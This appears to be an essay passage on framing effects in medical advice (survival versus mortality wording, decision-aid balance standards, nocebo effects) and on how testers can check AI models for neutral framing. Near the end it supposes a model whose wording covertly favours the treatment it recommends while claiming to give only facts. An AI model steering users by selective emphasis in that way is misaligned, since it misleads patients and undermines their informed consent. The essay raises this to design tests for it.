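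One patient writes that 90 of 100 people survive surgery, and another writes that 10 die. After the first step, the model has the same information about both, so it gives both the same recommendation. If its answers don't vary randomly, the category-change rate, direct reversal rate and signed shift are all zero. But every answer describes the outcome only in terms of survival.

Changing "survivors" to "deaths" in the third step would produce a model that always states the unfavourable side and scores exactly the same on every measure of question sensitivity. If reading only about survivors made people 6 percentage points more likely to accept surgery than reading both figures, the model that always states survivors would raise acceptance by 6 points among all its users. A less consistent model that echoed each user's wording would have this effect only on users who had written about survivors.

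Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give consistent but inappropriate recommendations, and that some variation may be justified when the user hasn't stated relevant preferences.

The model that always mentions survivors meets several definitions of neutrality, because it treats surgery and radiation alike, uses one format, gives consistent advice and matches the clinic's leaflet. It fails only when a tester checks whether it states both sides or measures what its readers decide. A developer who wants a "neutral" model therefore has to say which definitions it should meet and which take priority when they conflict. For example, the model can't match the clinic's leaflet and also state both sides.

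### Standards for patient decision aids

People who write patient decision aids (leaflets, videos or websites that help patients choose between treatments) have faced this problem for longer than AI developers. Their standards require balanced information, but Abhyankar and colleagues reviewed 40 articles on the subject and found that only 12 defined balance. They combined these definitions to define balance as a complete and unbiased presentation of the options and the information about them, in content and format, that lets people process the information without bias.

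"Complete" is fairly clear, since it means covering all the relevant options and their risks, benefits and uncertainties. Abhyankar and colleagues explain "unbiased" as giving equal weight to positive and negative information and avoiding value judgements, and they count the choice between positive and negative frames as part of the format. But the definition also requires readers to process the information "without bias", which raises the same difficulty as informed choice, because someone has to know what an unbiased decision would look like. Abhyankar and colleagues admit that the definition is hard to apply, partly because "information must be framed one way or another".

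Ten of the studies they reviewed measured balance with at least ten people, and all ten did so by asking the users. The share who called an aid completely balanced was 71–96% for the six aids that set out the options side by side and 16–57% for the other four, two of which the reviewers could not classify by layout. The aids covered different decisions and patients, so something other than layout could explain the gap.

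These ratings also can't show that an aid is balanced. A typical side-by-side table states how many people out of 100 experience each outcome, so every cell still names only one side of that outcome. A reader may see two tidy columns and call the aid balanced without noticing that they count only survivors or omit a side effect. Abhyankar and colleagues similarly warn that the ratings do not assess whether the content, or the way the aid expresses probabilities, is balanced.

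The collaboration that maintains the standards published a new version in June 2026, after two rounds of voting in which 202 patients, clinicians, researchers and policy makers from 26 countries took part. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) lists seven criteria that a text must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that are essential for reducing biased decisions, and 54 that might improve the aid's quality. The standards replace a general demand for neutrality with many specific requirements, and a developer could do the same for a model. However, agreement among experts shows only that a requirement seems sensible, not that it changes what patients decide.

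### Whether framing effects are irrational

How much a tester should worry about a framing effect depends partly on whether it is a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman thought it was, because they considered description invariance an essential condition for any theory of rational choice, so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Philosophers call a similar rule the extensionality principle. In *Against extensionality* (2022), José Luis Bermúdez states it as the rule that framing should not affect preferences, values or decisions. If this rule is correct, every framing effect is irrational.

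Sher and McKenzie keep the rule but apply it to fewer cases because of information leakage. They suggest that researchers overlooked leakage because they pictured an experiment as putting a bare fact in someone's head. This defence covers a patient who treats "10 die" as a warning from the surgeon, but not one who knows that a coin toss decided the wording and still reacts differently.

Bermúdez goes further and argues that some framing effects are rational even when a person knows that two descriptions refer to the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon, a king in Greek tragedy, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon may prefer following Artemis's will to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter, while knowing that "following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" describe the same act. Bermúdez calls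 such preferences quasi-cyclical and considers them rational because each description brings out a real reason for or against the act.

One reply is that each of these preferences holds only "other things being equal". Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess and would rather not kill his daughter. These preferences conflict, but they do not form a cycle. Another reply is that the frame can be part of what a person chooses. If acting as an obedient servant differs from acting as a murderer, then Agamemnon is comparing two different outcomes, and his preferences don't violate the extensionality principle. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, examines the same question as part of Bermúdez's attempt to broaden the ideal of rational deliberation.

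The dispute with Bermúdez matters less for treatment figures than it first appears. Kühberger points out that it is harder to defend different preferences for a project with a "70% success" rate and one with a "30% failure" rate. Agamemnon has different reasons to weigh when he sees the same act as obedience and as murder, but "90 survive" and "10 die" give a patient the same reason, counted in two ways. Bermúdez's argument has more force for emphasis framing, where each version presents a different consideration. Druckman (2001), in a separate review of research on politics, likewise found that citizens mostly use frames competently and with good reasoning, with isolated exceptions.

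Telling people that a coin toss decided the wording, as in the proposed experiment with the £10 ticket, would help settle the disagreement between Tversky and Kahneman's view and Sher and McKenzie's. If the effect remained, its defenders would have to rely on the argument about people with no settled preference. McKenzie and colleagues extend their criticism of description invariance to other rules of consistency, including the rule that a preference should not depend on how people are asked about it.

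People can respond rationally to a model's wording and still be misled. A patient who hears a surgeon mention deaths may be right to infer that the surgeon is worried. If a model mentions deaths only because that wording was common in its training text, the same inference misleads the patient, because the wording carries no information about the operation. Developers therefore have a reason to care about answer valence whether or not responding to framing is rational.

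### Whether some influence is unavoidable

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument that influence on choice is unavoidable. Their example is a cafeteria whose customers take more of the food they see first. The manager has to put something first and so can't avoid affecting what people eat. The manager may as well choose an order that is good for them, while leaving every dish available. Similarly, a model that describes surgery has to mention something first.

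Critics accept that some influence is unavoidable but deny that this justifies directing people towards a particular choice. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell replied that a planner can use the same psychological research to help people choose more rationally, instead of using their irrational tendencies to steer them. A cafeteria could rotate its dishes, and a model could give both survival and mortality rates, vary which comes first and invite the user to ask for more. Some influence would remain, but it would not consistently favour surgery.

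A similar disagreement exists over decision aids. Abhyankar and colleagues report that some people would let an aid favor one option to correct a bias the patient already has, for instance by listing a neglected option first or showing what similar patients chose. Others want the aid to stay balanced and address misconceptions in a separate section. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that a text meant to increase the use of a clearly beneficial treatment could be called a "health promotion tool", so that nobody mistakes it for impartial help with a decision.

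The separate section seems the better choice for a model, because it rarely has information about what a patient already believes. An answer that leans towards surgery might correct one patient's unfounded fear but reinforce another's overconfidence. If a patient says that nobody survives lung surgery, the model can reply that 90 of 100 people do, without needing to slant the rest of the answer.

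### When the wording changes the outcome

The wording of a side-effect warning can affect the risk it describes, because expecting a headache can help to cause one. This is called the nocebo effect. With most other medical risks, wording can affect only the patient's decision. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* cites estimates that the nocebo effect accounts for between 40% and 100% of drug side effects. Doctors have to warn patients about side effects to get informed consent, even though the warning can do harm.

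The review found only six studies of whether favourable wording reduces the harm. Four of them compared statements about how many people will have a side effect with statements about how many will not. In three of these, people reported fewer or milder side effects after the favourable version. The effects were small, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.24.

Only one of the four studies tested patients. Researchers gave 292 people with heart or lung disease a flu vaccine and described its side effects either favourably or unfavourably. Three days later, those who had received the favourable version reported muscle pain and chills less often and had missed less work. In another study, of placebo tablets, 32% of people reported side effects after the favourable leaflet and 47% after the unfavourable one. But the leaflets differed in more than valence, because the favourable one called a headache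 "uncommon" and the other called it "very common". In a third study, the benefit of the favourable description was present 15 minutes after people took a placebo but gone a day later.

The study that found no framing effect shows how much the warning itself can matter. Researchers pretended to stimulate participants' brains and checked five times whether participants had a headache. Those given no warning reported a headache at 0.5 of the five checks on average, compared with 1.3 after a favourably worded warning and 1.6 after an unfavourable one. Leaving out the warning would have prevented most of the headaches, but participants were entitled to know about the possible side effect.

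Such cases undermine the idea that two wordings state the same fact. Suppose 40 of 100 people get a sore arm when a leaflet states "40 of 100 will get a sore arm", but only 30 do when it gives the number who will not. The first leaflet is accurate. The logically equivalent statement, "60 of 100 will not get a sore arm", is inaccurate because 70 of the people who read it will not. An accurate favourable leaflet would have to give the figure as 70, which is not equivalent to the first leaflet. Giving no figure would produce yet another rate, so neutral wording has no single true figure to report.

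A developer then has to choose between reducing harm and ensuring informed consent, two aims that usually go together. Favourable wording may reduce harm, but it could also make people underestimate the risk, and their consent would then not be informed. The vaccine trial is somewhat reassuring because both groups overestimated the risk of side effects, and those who had read the favourable version were closer to the stated figures. It was the only one of the six studies to measure this, so the result may not hold for other treatments.

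When expecting a symptom can cause it, the evidence gives a modest reason to mention the people who are unaffected. This reason does not extend to deaths during surgery, which a patient's expectations are unlikely to affect as much. A model could give the figures for both affected and unaffected people while a patient is deciding about a vaccine. If the patient asks afterwards what to expect, the model could then emphasise how many people feel fine. None of the six studies tested this approach, and the first answer might already have created the expectation of symptoms.

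### What AI developers ask of their models

Published rules for models' behaviour address selective emphasis, but they do not settle how to word a survival rate. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, told models to assume an objective point of view by default. They also forbade models to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, including through selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats deliberately creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. It also lets Claude choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, as long as this does not mislead.

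Neither rule clearly forbids an answer that mentions only the 90 survivors. The figure is true, it implies the number of deaths, and a model might give it to comfort a frightened patient rather than to promote surgery. A single answer cannot show whether the model is promoting a treatment. A tester would have to check across many answers whether the model states the favourable side more often for the treatment it recommends than for the alternative. If it reports how many patients survive surgery when it recommends surgery, but how many die when it recommends radiation, its wording reinforces its advice.

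People also describe options in ways that favour the one they recommend. This is less misleading when the recommendation is stated openly, and more worrying when a model claims to be giving only the facts. A test for framing effects should therefore include questions that ask for information without a recommendation, such as "What are the results of surgery and radiation?" The tester can separately ask the model which treatment it would recommend, then check whether its supposedly neutral description favoured that treatment.
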